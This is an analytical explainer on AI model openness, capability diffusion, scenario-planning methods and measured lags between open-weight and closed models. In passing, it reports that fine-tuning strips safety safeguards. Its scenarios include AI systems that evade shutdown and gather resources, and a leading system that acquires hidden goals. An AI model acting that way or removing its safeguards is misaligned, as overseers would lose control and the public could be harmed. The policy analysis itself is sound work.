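# Model openness and capability diffusion as a driver in AI scenarios

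## What model openness and capability diffusion mean

Model openness is the degree to which a developer lets other people have an AI model itself, rather than only use it through the developer's service. Capability diffusion is the spread of a given level of AI capability to more actors, and more kinds of actors, over time. In AI scenarios, the speed of this spread is treated as a driver, meaning an assumption that changes much of what follows. For example, if only three companies have models that can find serious flaws in software, a government that wants to limit their use has to deal with only those three. If anyone can download such a model, the government has to deal with everyone who has a copy and a computer powerful enough to run it, but hospitals, small firms and poorer countries can also use the model without asking permission.

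Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best downloadable model 93 days behind the closed ones on 3 December 2026. What such a figure means for a scenario depends on what has spread and to whom, and "diffusion" in its everyday sense leaves both unclear.

### Models, weights and fine-tuning

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of numbers, called weights, and a program that does arithmetic on them. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares the weights to dials. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions or trillions of them, using vast amounts of text and other data, until the model can predict and then generate humanlike content. Much of what the model has learned is in the weights.

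Running a finished model is separate from training it. The computer turns a user's request into numbers and uses the weights to calculate the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It repeats this until the answer is complete. This requires no training data, only enough memory to hold the weights and enough computing power, or compute, to do the arithmetic at a useful speed.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can adjust them with new data to add a skill or remove safeguards (the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks). *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the cost and effort of altering a model's outputs this way as minimal. Further training on a larger budget can improve a model's general performance. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, made Kimi K3.1 Pro from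 Kimi K3 without repeating the initial training. The new version scored about 55 on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, up from about 44 for Kimi K3, according to Huxiu's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026).

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests through an app or an API, which connects their software to the developer's. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves it for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, so that outsiders can study and replicate the work. Few releases meet that standard. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative, the body behind the best-known definition,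 asks for. Özcan and colleagues point out that users cannot reproduce a model without its training code and data. They can modify the model they have, but they lack the means to build its successor from scratch.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders release options in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud or API, downloadable, and fully open. The step to "downloadable" matters most for scenarios. Before that step, the developer can refuse a customer, watch for abuse, or withdraw the model, but it has no technical means of doing any of these to someone who runs a private copy.

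### What a scenario and a critical uncertainty are for

A scenario is a structured account of one way the future might go. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) offers policymakers five scenarios, without estimates of how likely each is. A department tests a plan by assuming each scenario in turn has happened and looking for those in which the plan fails.

One reason to use scenarios is that AI forecasting has a poor record. Convergence Analysis, a research group that applies scenario methods to AI risk, cites a 2019 tournament on AI progress at the forecasting site Metaculus, in which the predictions narrowly beat chance. It also cites a later tournament in which subject experts and practised forecasters debated for months without converging on the risk from AI. Scenarios let planners look for strategies that work across several futures without first settling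 which is most likely. They also show which forecasts would be useful. If a strategy works in only two of five scenarios, it matters how likely those two are.

Scenario writers make their scenarios usefully different by varying critical uncertainties, which are factors they judge both highly important and highly uncertain. Important factors whose course is predictable stay the same in every scenario. Writers vary the uncertain factors together because a judgement about one can reverse when another changes. Convergence Analysis gives the example of someone who would rather have human-level AI in twenty years than in five, and who would rather that making AI safe turned out easy than hard. If it does turn out easy, that person might prefer the earlier date. The effects of rapid diffusion likewise depend on what the model can do, since the spread of a model that helps to design pathogens would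 lead to a very different world from the spread of one that drafts letters.

### Four things that people call diffusion

Writers on AI use "diffusion" for at least four different things, and an argument about one of them often fails for another.

| Term | Question | What tends to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Has the developer released the weights? | The developer's own decision |
| Capability diffusion | How many actors, and of what kinds, can obtain a given level of capability? | Releases, thefts, rival models, falling prices |
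| Concentration | How few companies and countries build the best models? | Money, compute, skilled staff |
| Adoption | Who uses AI, how much, and for what? | Usefulness, reliability, trust, law |

Kimi K3.1 Pro became more open without becoming more capable. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026 as a service and promised the weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported their release on 5 November. The model was therefore closed for about twelve days before it became open-weight. Customers who were content to rent it gained little from the release, but it greatly benefited companies that wanted to keep their data on their own machines and anyone who wanted to train the safeguards away.

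A developer can also release weights without adding to capability diffusion. If the new model is weaker than others already available for download, nobody gains an ability they lacked before, so counts of open models are a limited measure of diffusion. *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*, an article on the OECD's AI site, reports that open-weight models made up more than half of all commercially available foundation models in 2025. That share reflects developers' release decisions, and it would be the same if all of those models were years behind the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached. The article adds that their average performance has in fact improved rapidly since early 2024. Capability can also spread without any release of weights, when closed services cut their prices or when more companies learn to build comparable closed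 models.

Market concentration and capability diffusion can increase together. The Government Office for Science expects the market for frontier models to remain highly concentrated toward 2030, but it also expects many capabilities behind the frontier to become commodities, with widely available models in a growing range of products. A few companies would build the best systems, while almost everyone would have access to the previous year's capabilities. Describing such a world only as "AI is concentrating" or only as "AI is spreading" would be accurate but incomplete.

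Neither openness nor capability alone determines how widely AI is used. ChatGPT, a closed product, grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025, according to the Government Office for Science. By contrast, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) assert in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, the open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. That is surely too sweeping, but they are comparing R1 with the summer of 2026, when Fireworks, a company that runs open models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day. They put this at twice the volume of OpenAI's API, though the OpenAI figure is from the end of March and the Fireworks figure is from August. The Government Office for Science also accepts that AI could become more capable while adoption stays low,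 if legal, organisational or cultural barriers hold.

For these reasons, the British set treats "Distribution and model access" and "Adoption" as separate critical uncertainties. The first still combines openness, price and the concentration of developers on a single scale.

### Three routes by which models spread

A capability that one company has built can reach others through open release, theft or replication, and what the recipients get depends on the route.

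In an open release, the developer publishes the model's weights, and anyone with an internet connection can download them the same day. Developers often add material that makes the model easier to use. When Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 in July 2026, it also released a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Developers usually don't release the training data or the full training recipe.

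A thief can copy the same weights that an open release would publish, and the copy is exactly as capable as the original. Theft typically gives the model to only one more actor, perhaps without the developer's knowledge, because a thief has reasons to keep the copy private. If the thief posts the weights online, the effect is the same as an open release, but without the developer's consent. Intruders may instead take material such as training code or research notes, which gives them a method, but they must still build the model.

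In replication, another developer builds a model of similar ability without copying the weights, drawing on published research, staff hired from the leader or its own discoveries. It may also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only the outputs that a closed service already sells to its customers, so keeping the weights secret does not fully prevent it. Replicators pay for their own training run, unlike those who download or steal weights, but they gain their own weights and, in most cases, the ability to make the next model.

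This last difference grows with time. A downloaded or stolen copy stays at the level it had when it was copied, unless its holder improves it with further training, while frontier models keep improving. A replicator can try to keep pace. One route can also lead to another, because a replicator that publishes its weights makes the capability it has matched available to everyone.

### Having the weights and running them at scale

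The largest open models are easier to download than to run. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion weights. The memory a model needs, in bytes, is roughly the number of weights multiplied by the number of bits that store each one, divided by eight. Moonshot AI compressed most of K3's weights to about four bits, and the average is about 4.5, so the files take up 2.78 trillion × 4.5 ÷ 8, or about 1.56 trillion bytes (1.56 terabytes). A few ordinary hard drives can store that, but running the model requires loading it into the fast memory of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic.

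The chip maker AMD (2026) calculated that K3 fits on one server with eight of its MI355X GPUs, each with 288 gibibytes of memory (a gibibyte is slightly more than a gigabyte). The weights take up about 191 gibibytes on each GPU. One conversation of a million tokens, the longest the model accepts, raises that to about 205, before overheads.

K3 is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its weights sit in 896 blocks, and it uses only 16 of these for any one token. Each token therefore involves about 103 billion weights, under 4% of the total, which greatly reduces the arithmetic. But the next token may require different blocks, so users still need enough memory to hold the whole model.

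One server is the minimum for running K3. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the K3 guide for the widely used serving software vLLM, lists a minimum of eight GPUs of the newest class and recommends several machines for production traffic. Hyperstack, a cloud vendor, reports that Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerators (GPUs or similar chips). A user's deployment report on Moonshot AI's download page suggests why. It describes K3 running on two machines with sixteen Nvidia H200 GPUs in total. The model produced 16.8 tokens a second for a single request. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens a second, or fewer than three for each request.

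At that rate the sixteen GPUs would produce about 12.7 million tokens a day. Fireworks processes 40 trillion, about three million times as many. The comparison is unfair to the small installation because its chips are a generation old and lack direct support for K3's compressed number format, and its throughput was still rising at 54 requests. A hosting company's total also covers many models and probably counts the text they read as well as the text they write. Even if these differences account for a factor of a hundred, Fireworks would still process about thirty thousand times as much.

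Moonshot AI ran into the same constraint. Three days after it unveiled K3, demand had exhausted its computing capacity and it stopped accepting new subscribers, Krywko reports. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that this gives developers a commercial reason to publish weights, because other companies' data centres can then serve users the developer cannot. Those companies need not depend on American chips. Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro, which is the same size as K3, on its Ascend systems, according to TechNode.

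People without such hardware can pay a company to run the model for them. Moonshot AI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to Huxiu, so a long working session may cost a few dollars. The company running the model can see requests and refuse them, which restores some of the control lost when people download the model. *Beyond Release (2025)* distinguishes release, which concerns whether a component is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, how usable the system is and its utility to the user.

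None of this applies to small models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models in July 2025 were about 400 times the size of others, and Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that fits on a phone and works without a signal. Having the weights of a model that small is nearly the same as being able to use them. The difference grows for models near the frontier, which most scenarios focus on.

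### Four hard cases

Suppose a closed chatbot has a billion users, somewhat more than ChatGPT had in late 2025. Whether its capabilities have diffused depends on the use. A billion people can get help with code or letters, on the developer's terms and for as long as the developer allows. They cannot get help making a nerve agent, as long as the safeguards hold. A scenario author therefore has to specify the use when describing who can obtain a closed model's capabilities.

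A downloadable model with trillions of weights, such as K3.1 Pro, reaches three groups of different sizes. Anyone with enough storage can keep the files. Anyone who can buy or rent at least a top-class server can run the model privately and alter it. That includes states, universities, many companies and a well-funded criminal group, but few individuals. Anyone with a little money can use the model through a host, under that host's rules. A scenario about private misuse depends on who can run the model privately, while one about cheap access to expertise depends mostly on who can use it through a host.

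If one state steals a frontier model, the number of users barely changes. No developer has released anything, and nobody outside that state's agencies uses the stolen copy. But a very consequential kind of actor now has all the model's capabilities, and its engineers can remove any safeguards they choose. This is why the definition of capability diffusion refers to the kinds of actors as well as their number. Concentration may not have changed, because the state can run and fine-tune this model without being able to build the next one. How much the state gains will depend on its compute, as K3's hardware needs illustrate.

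When a training method leaks without any weights, knowledge spreads, but nobody new has a capable model immediately. Only organisations with the compute, data and engineers for a large training run can use the method. If some of them do, capability diffuses later through replication, and concentration may also fall because they can use the method again on their next model. A list of downloadable models would not show this diffusion unless one of those organisations released its model's weights.

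## How scenario sets turn diffusion into a variable

To vary diffusion between scenarios, an author has to reduce it to something that can be high in one and low in another. The Government Office for Science scores "Distribution and model access" from 1 to 5, as one of the six critical uncertainties in its 2026 set.

At 1, a few companies and countries monopolise frontier development, closed models far outperform open-weight ones, and high costs and restricted releases limit the public's access to the best systems. At 5, many companies and countries compete at the frontier, open-weight and closed models are about equally capable, and anyone can afford and use the best systems. The scale covers only what the office considers plausible for 2030, so more extreme worlds are conceivable in both directions.

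The office scores the other five uncertainties the same way. A high security score means that AI systems stay under human control and malicious use is limited.

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Distribution in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | The US has a narrow lead, open-weight models have gained ground, companies compete on price |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | Many companies and countries compete, and open-weight models are close to the best closed ones |
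| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | Several US companies lead, open-weight models have partly caught up, compute is scarce |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | Two US companies dominate, and open-weight models are about 18 months behind |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | A US public-private partnership controls the best systems, and the public gets them months later |

These scores are judgements, and the office has two for Slow Burn: 3 in the scenario itself and 2 in an annex.

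### Open Frontier and Transformation Economy

In Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028 because conflict disrupts supply chains and compute runs short. Closed models still drive the most advanced research, but most businesses don't need them and choose open-weight models, which are cheaper and use less compute. The leading developers lose value in 2028, which sets off a wider market correction. By 2030 American, European and Chinese providers compete in a more stable market, and middle powers depend less on the US. But outside the US and Europe, Chinese systems have become the default, which gives China influence over standards and infrastructure.

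The security score is low even though outsiders can examine open-weight models thoroughly and developers have made progress in getting them to behave as intended. Users can easily remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, authorities find the models hard to monitor, and companies have cut spending on safety research. States and criminal groups use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown. Meanwhile, businesses adapt open-weight models at very little cost, and productivity rises considerably.

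Slow Burn has the same capability score, and much of its description of what AI can do is identical word for word. Its distribution is middling and its security much better, because defensive uses of AI generally keep pace with attacks. Comparing the two scenarios does not isolate the effect of openness, because adoption and international cooperation also differ, and the authors chose to have defence keep up in one world and fall behind in the other. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a capability score, but in that pair the world with wider distribution is more secure. Earlier accidents there have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards.

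In Transformation Economy, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029. Only two companies, both American, have the capital and compute to train the leading models. They also control important inputs and the channels that bring AI to customers. Some rivals have collapsed and others have retreated to niches. British firms automate with foreign models, which sends much of the profit abroad while British unemployment rises to recession levels. Some countries' access to the best systems depends on their geopolitical alignment.

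Yet AI is affordable for most purposes in this world, and a model costs much less than the worker it replaces. Open-weight models are 18 months behind but still help attackers significantly. A distribution score of 1 doesn't convey either fact.

### How 32 combinations became five scenarios

The method comes from an earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), which officials built in 2023 with advice from more than 70 experts. They grouped 27 uncertain factors into five categories: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. For each category, they described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

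The team then tested the combinations for consistency using a technique called morphological analysis. They compared outcomes in pairs and asked whether both could hold in the same world. This is quicker than judging whole futures, because rejecting one pair rules out every combination that contains it, which with five axes is eight of the 32. Thirteen combinations passed the test. Experts then voted on which were diverse and interesting enough to keep, and the team wrote five into full scenarios.

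The results of such a test depend heavily on the definitions of the axes. In 2023, "open access" meant more start-ups and open-source models, along with lower compute requirements, less investment in each model and plentiful chips and data. "Controlled access" meant the reverse. The experts thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, partly because very capable models would probably need a lot of data and compute. But high compute requirements were already part of the definition of controlled access, so this judgement was partly circular. The axis also did not allow for a company that paid for an expensive model and then published its weights.

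One of the final five scenarios, "Unpredictable Advanced AI", nevertheless combined high capability with open access, scoring 5 on both. In it, developers release very capable but unpredictable open-source models, and misuse and accidents do serious harm, although the potential benefits are large. "AI 'Wild West'" had the same access score but a capability score of 3. Many actors, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the sheer number of them.

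These two open scenarios scored 1 and 2 for safety, while the three with controlled access all scored 4 or 5. A policymaker using the 2023 set could therefore easily have concluded that openness was the main danger. The 2026 set partly corrects this with Take-Off, a largely closed scenario that is the least secure of the five because the leading AI system has acquired hidden goals during training. There is still no scenario with very wide distribution and good security.

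### The missing combination

None of the 2026 scenarios combines high capability with wide distribution. Distribution is never above 3 where capability is 3, and it is only 2 where capability is 5.

The revision removed both of the earlier examples. The office turned "AI 'Wild West'" into Open Frontier and lowered its capability score from 3 to 1 so that it would represent a slowdown. It merged "Unpredictable Advanced AI" with "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" to make Take-Off, on the grounds that the two overlapped. Both dealt with AI that doesn't do what its makers intend, but their access scores had been 5 and 1, and the merged scenario stayed near the closed end.

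The Government Office for Science gives reasons for expecting capability and distribution to move in opposite directions. If progress is fast, it is probably because leading companies have spent heavily on data and compute, and those companies will control access. If progress is slow, start-ups and open-weight developers may catch up. But the office says that catching up is not guaranteed, and that the gap between open and closed models, which it put at around three months, has narrowed even during the recent rapid progress.

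The argument from cost is a good one about who can train frontier models, but those who can may still publish the weights. A company that is behind may do so to win users, and a government may want its country's models to become the standard abroad. Under the office's own estimate of three months, fast progress and strong open-weight models already exist together.

Augmented Growth comes closest to continuing that world. Its open-weight models have "partially narrowed the gap" by 2030. If this means the gap is less than three months, the set does contain a capable world with nearly up-to-date open models, and the distribution score of 3 obscures it. But the scenario does little to explore the consequences. Better safeguards and defensive AI stop most large-scale threats, and the spread of dangerous systems remains a problem for the future.

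The omission matters most to planners who assume AI will be advanced. The Department of Health and Social Care assumed this when it adapted the set for health and care, choosing Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, whose distribution scores are 3, 1 and 2. Among other things, it wanted to know whether Britain would build or buy its AI and whether the health system would become locked in to one platform. The answers could be very different if hospitals could download a model as good as the suppliers' own. A safety plan that relied on a few suppliers to refuse dangerous requests would also fail then.

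The office does tell users that the real future will mix elements of several scenarios, and it encourages them to test plans against sudden shocks, such as the big technology companies falling behind the frontier and not catching up. Open Frontier is also a demanding test, since its AI systems outperform experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. But departments have to write their own scenario if they want to know what happens when everyone can download an AI system that does most remote work. They would need to consider the gains as well as the dangers, because British firms running their own copies might keep some of the profits that go abroad in Transformation Economy.

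### Speed and concentration on separate axes

A scenario set can also vary speed and concentration independently. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, maps five scenarios by whether progress is gradual or fast and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop the most advanced AI. Each scenario has two endings. Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) say in *Advanced AI* that the map's dimensions are "not precisely defined" and that each scenario's position is approximate.

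The scenarios rest on a more detailed list. In its account of the method, the Centre for Future Generations sets out nine yes-or-no questions, three of which concern diffusion directly:

- Are the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁷ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual steps of arithmetic) publicly available?
- Is one developer at least a year ahead of its competitors?
- Is the leading American developer less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one?

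Nine such questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. It revised the stories after consulting experts.

Openness is a separate question in this set, so the set can include the combination missing from the British one. In the "Take-off" scenario, AI systems do nearly all of the leading companies' research by 2028, and the weights of very capable models are public. The developers have plausible motives. An American company publishes a model already five months out of date, with the support of officials who worry that Chinese open models will otherwise become the world's default. Its Chinese rival later releases two of its three superintelligent models because it fears that American firms are gaining too much power, but keeps the strongest behind a controlled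 service. Training is extremely expensive throughout, but capability can still spread this way if just one developer can afford the training and sees an advantage in publishing the result.

The two endings of "Big AI" come closer to comparing release policies. They share a history until early 2027, by which time a few American companies dominate. In "The agent economy", the United States bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU responds by requiring publicly funded models to be open, and a European company trains a competitive model. One American firm leaves Europe, but customers have an alternative.

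In "Silicon blackmail", the American government stops cloud providers from hosting the training of large open-weight models and threatens other countries with tighter chip controls if they don't comply. Europeans are left with few alternatives, so American firms' hints that they may leave are a serious threat. Large open-weight models face American restrictions in both endings. The endings differ in whether anyone else can still build a competitive model, and a variable that recorded only American release policy would not capture that difference.

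The centre left out scenarios with powerful open-weight models and no large-scale misuse. It considered such a world plausible, but thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios. That is reasonable for a planning exercise. However, because the centre chose to have misuse follow open releases, its scenarios shouldn't count as evidence that open release leads to disaster. Neither organisation's scenarios give planners much help in working out which defences would make wide access safe.

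### What a single score can hide

The details of the British set's scenarios suggest that Take-Off is no more open than Transformation Economy, although its higher distribution score (2, compared with 1) implies that it should be.

| | Transformation Economy (1) | Take-Off (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds the best systems | Two US companies | One US public-private partnership, with China catching up |
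| What the public can use | The leading systems | Systems about six months behind the frontier |
| Open-weight models | About 18 months behind | Further behind than before, since notable developers have stopped releasing them |
| Price | Affordable for most uses, high for some research | Relatively affordable |

In Take-Off, only the US government has the best systems at first. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK) get limited access several months later, and the public gets access several months after that. Transformation Economy would be better for a business that wants the best available model, and probably for a researcher who wants new weights to download. Take-Off presumably scores higher because China is a serious competitor, which matters a great deal to a defence ministry but much less to a hospital.

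The problem arises because market structure, the gap between open and closed models, and price can each change without the others. Suppose ten companies in five countries sell equally good closed models at low prices, and the best open-weight model is two years behind. Governments could ask every provider to refuse a dangerous customer, and customers could switch suppliers if one raised its prices. Now suppose one company is far ahead of everyone else but publishes its weights on the day it finishes each model. Nobody could deny the model to anyone with the hardware to run it, but everyone would depend on that company for the next model. An author could reasonably give both worlds a 3 despite these differences.

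### Choosing a measure

A lag in months is the easiest measure to compare with events, because analysts already estimate it for real models. However, the lag depends on the date it is counted from. In the centre's "Take-off", the American company's open model is five months behind the company's internal systems when it is released. Counting only from the public release of closed models would underestimate how far behind outsiders were. The same lag also matters more when progress is fast, so it needs to come with an assumption about the speed of progress.

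Counting capable actors avoids the timing problem, but the author has to say whether "capable" means able to train a model, run one privately or only use it as a service. A simple count also gives a hospital the same weight as a hostile intelligence agency.

The cost of access is a useful variable for questions about jobs and growth, since a firm deciding whether to automate mostly cares about price and quality. It is little help with questions about misuse, because it doesn't distinguish a free download from a cheap service whose provider can refuse requests.

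An advantage of varying release policy is that companies and governments actually decide it. But a ban in one country doesn't determine what developers elsewhere publish, as "The agent economy" illustrates. Sets meant to test policy also can't build in the policy being tested. The Government Office for Science leaves out any action by the British government so that departments can try out their own ideas. A scenario that already assumed a British ban on open release wouldn't help them decide whether to have one. Decisions by foreign governments and companies can still vary.

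Fixed thresholds go out of date. In the centre's slow-progress scenario, "Plateau", the largest public models pass 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026. In "Take-off", the flagship models pass 10²⁹ FLOP by 2028. A model just over the centre's threshold for a "powerful" open-weight model would then have used about a hundredth of the leaders' training compute, but the answer to the yes-or-no question would be the same. Measuring open models against the current frontier avoids this problem.

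Authors also have to decide whether diffusion stays at one level or changes over time. The British scores describe the world in 2030, while the centre writes its scenarios as dated narratives, which makes reversals easier to see. In "Decentralised mayhem", one of the endings of "Plateau", an open-weight company matches the leader's breakthrough after four months. Its model has safeguards meant to resist harmful fine-tuning, but a research group defeats them by December 2027, and hackers are soon using altered copies. In 2028 the United States, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2029 the newest models are closed, but the altered copies are still on the internet. A single score for 2029 would combine these two facts, so it is better to record what people already have separately from what developers are still releasing.

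Each additional two-ended axis doubles the number of combinations. The 2026 British set has six axes, which allow 64 combinations of extremes, and splitting distribution into three axes would raise that to 256. But authors can say more about each scenario without adding new ones. The office already lists market structure, access and cost, open versus closed models, and capital as separate parts of its distribution variable, so it could keep its five scenarios and publish a score for each part. A department worried about misuse could then look at the gap between open and closed models, and one worried about dependence on foreign suppliers could look at who builds the best systems.

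## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The lag is the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach the same capability level. Analysts usually define that level as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or on an index that combines several benchmarks. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to about ten, and some differ even for the same model.

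### A worked example

Raschka measures the lag with Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 337 on it. The first closed model to score that high was Claude Fable 5.1, which the American developer Anthropic released on 1 September 2026. Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, so the lag was 64 days. If Raschka had counted only to the day Moonshot AI began selling access to the model, the lag would have been about 52 days.

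The 64-day figure was correct only on 4 November. The lag grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. If a model's weights come out L days behind and the next open leader follows T days later, the lag over that interval averages L + T/2. With a lag of 64 days at release and a successor 60 days later, the average would be 94 days. Estimates taken on release day are therefore lower than averages over time, even for the same models.

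These lags all measure how long ago closed models reached the level open-weight models are at now. The current gap to the best closed model is a separate measure. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points above K3.1 Pro. Nobody can yet convert that gap into a lag, because no open-weight model has reached 368. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, the gap in points jumped, while the lag kept growing by one day per day as before. A scenario author who wants to know when an open-weight model will match today's best closed model needs a forecast, for which past lags are only evidence.

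### Measurements of general ability

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023, or about 7 points on the index. For January to late May 2026, it found an average gap of four months and 8 points.

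Epoch calculated the later average by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as level with a closed one if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of those recalculations. This is a generous definition of catching up, and when Epoch required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

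This choice of rule makes more difference than the extra month between October and May. The two averages are also hard to compare because the earlier one covers almost three years and the later one covers five months. Epoch also revises its scores as new results arrive. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had about 135 points in the October 2025 data and about 141 in the May 2026 data, while OpenAI's GPT-5 stayed at 150. The gap between them shrank from about 15 points to about 9, although neither model had changed.

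CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimates models' abilities with a method borrowed from school examinations, treating models as students and test tasks as questions. A model with ability θ has a 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)) chance of solving a task with difficulty δ, which is one half when θ equals δ. CAISI fits the abilities and difficulties to all the results together, giving equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compares American with Chinese models rather than closed with open ones, but the leading Chinese models it tested in 2026 were open-weight.

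In the spring of 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it about level with GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had put it about level with closed models that were two months old. V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale, while GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, scored 1,260. Every 400 points on the scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

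### Measurements of hacking ability

Analysts have measured the lag in hacking ability separately, because governments most want to know how long defenders have there. The most detailed account is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded novice could do to ones that normally require a decade's experience. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. V4 Pro was about five months behind.

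AISI also ran models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier in hacking even at its release. AISI's headline estimate of a four- to seven-month lag therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. In internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months.

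AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it treats the network result as weaker evidence. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. Either failure would matter to an author writing about autonomous attacks.

AISI warned that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. A partial answer came in the autumn. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, can build working attacks on software from start to finish without human help. About five months earlier, Anthropic, which employs Fasano, Fleischer and their colleagues, had announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to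 do this. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) finds that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier on Epoch's index of hacking tests. The two findings are compatible because a model can gain an ability before it becomes as good at it as the first model that had it.

### One model, six lags

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many people measured it. Z.ai placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches it with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives separate results for hacking and overall ability, and AISI's two kinds of test give two more.

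| Test | Closed model at about the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Coding tests, by Z.ai's account | Between Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Opus 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 3.4 months |
| British short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| American hacking tests | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| American tests of overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
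| British simulated network attack | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 months |

The two governments' hacking results agree closely even though they used different tasks, so four months is a fairly solid figure for this model on short hacking problems. The developer's claim is the outlier, and CAISI has reason to doubt it because GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on an unpublished programming test than Opus 4.6, which is two months older than Opus 4.7.

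### Why the measurements disagree

Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because the questions may leak into its training data or its developer may keep adjusting it until its scores rise. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that open-weight developers tune harder for the public ones. In a comparison of 17 benchmarks from the spring of 2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones. The lag was measured as the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark. Several of the "private" tests were only partly private, so the true difference could be larger or smaller.

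CAISI's results for V4 Pro show the same pattern. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, the unpublished test in which a model has to rewrite a program in another language, they scored 44% and 60%. But leakage can't explain the whole pattern, because V4 Pro was also far behind on a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI describes as public, with 32% against 46%. The tests on which it kept up were mostly ones that every leading model nearly aced, which left little room for a better model to pull ahead.

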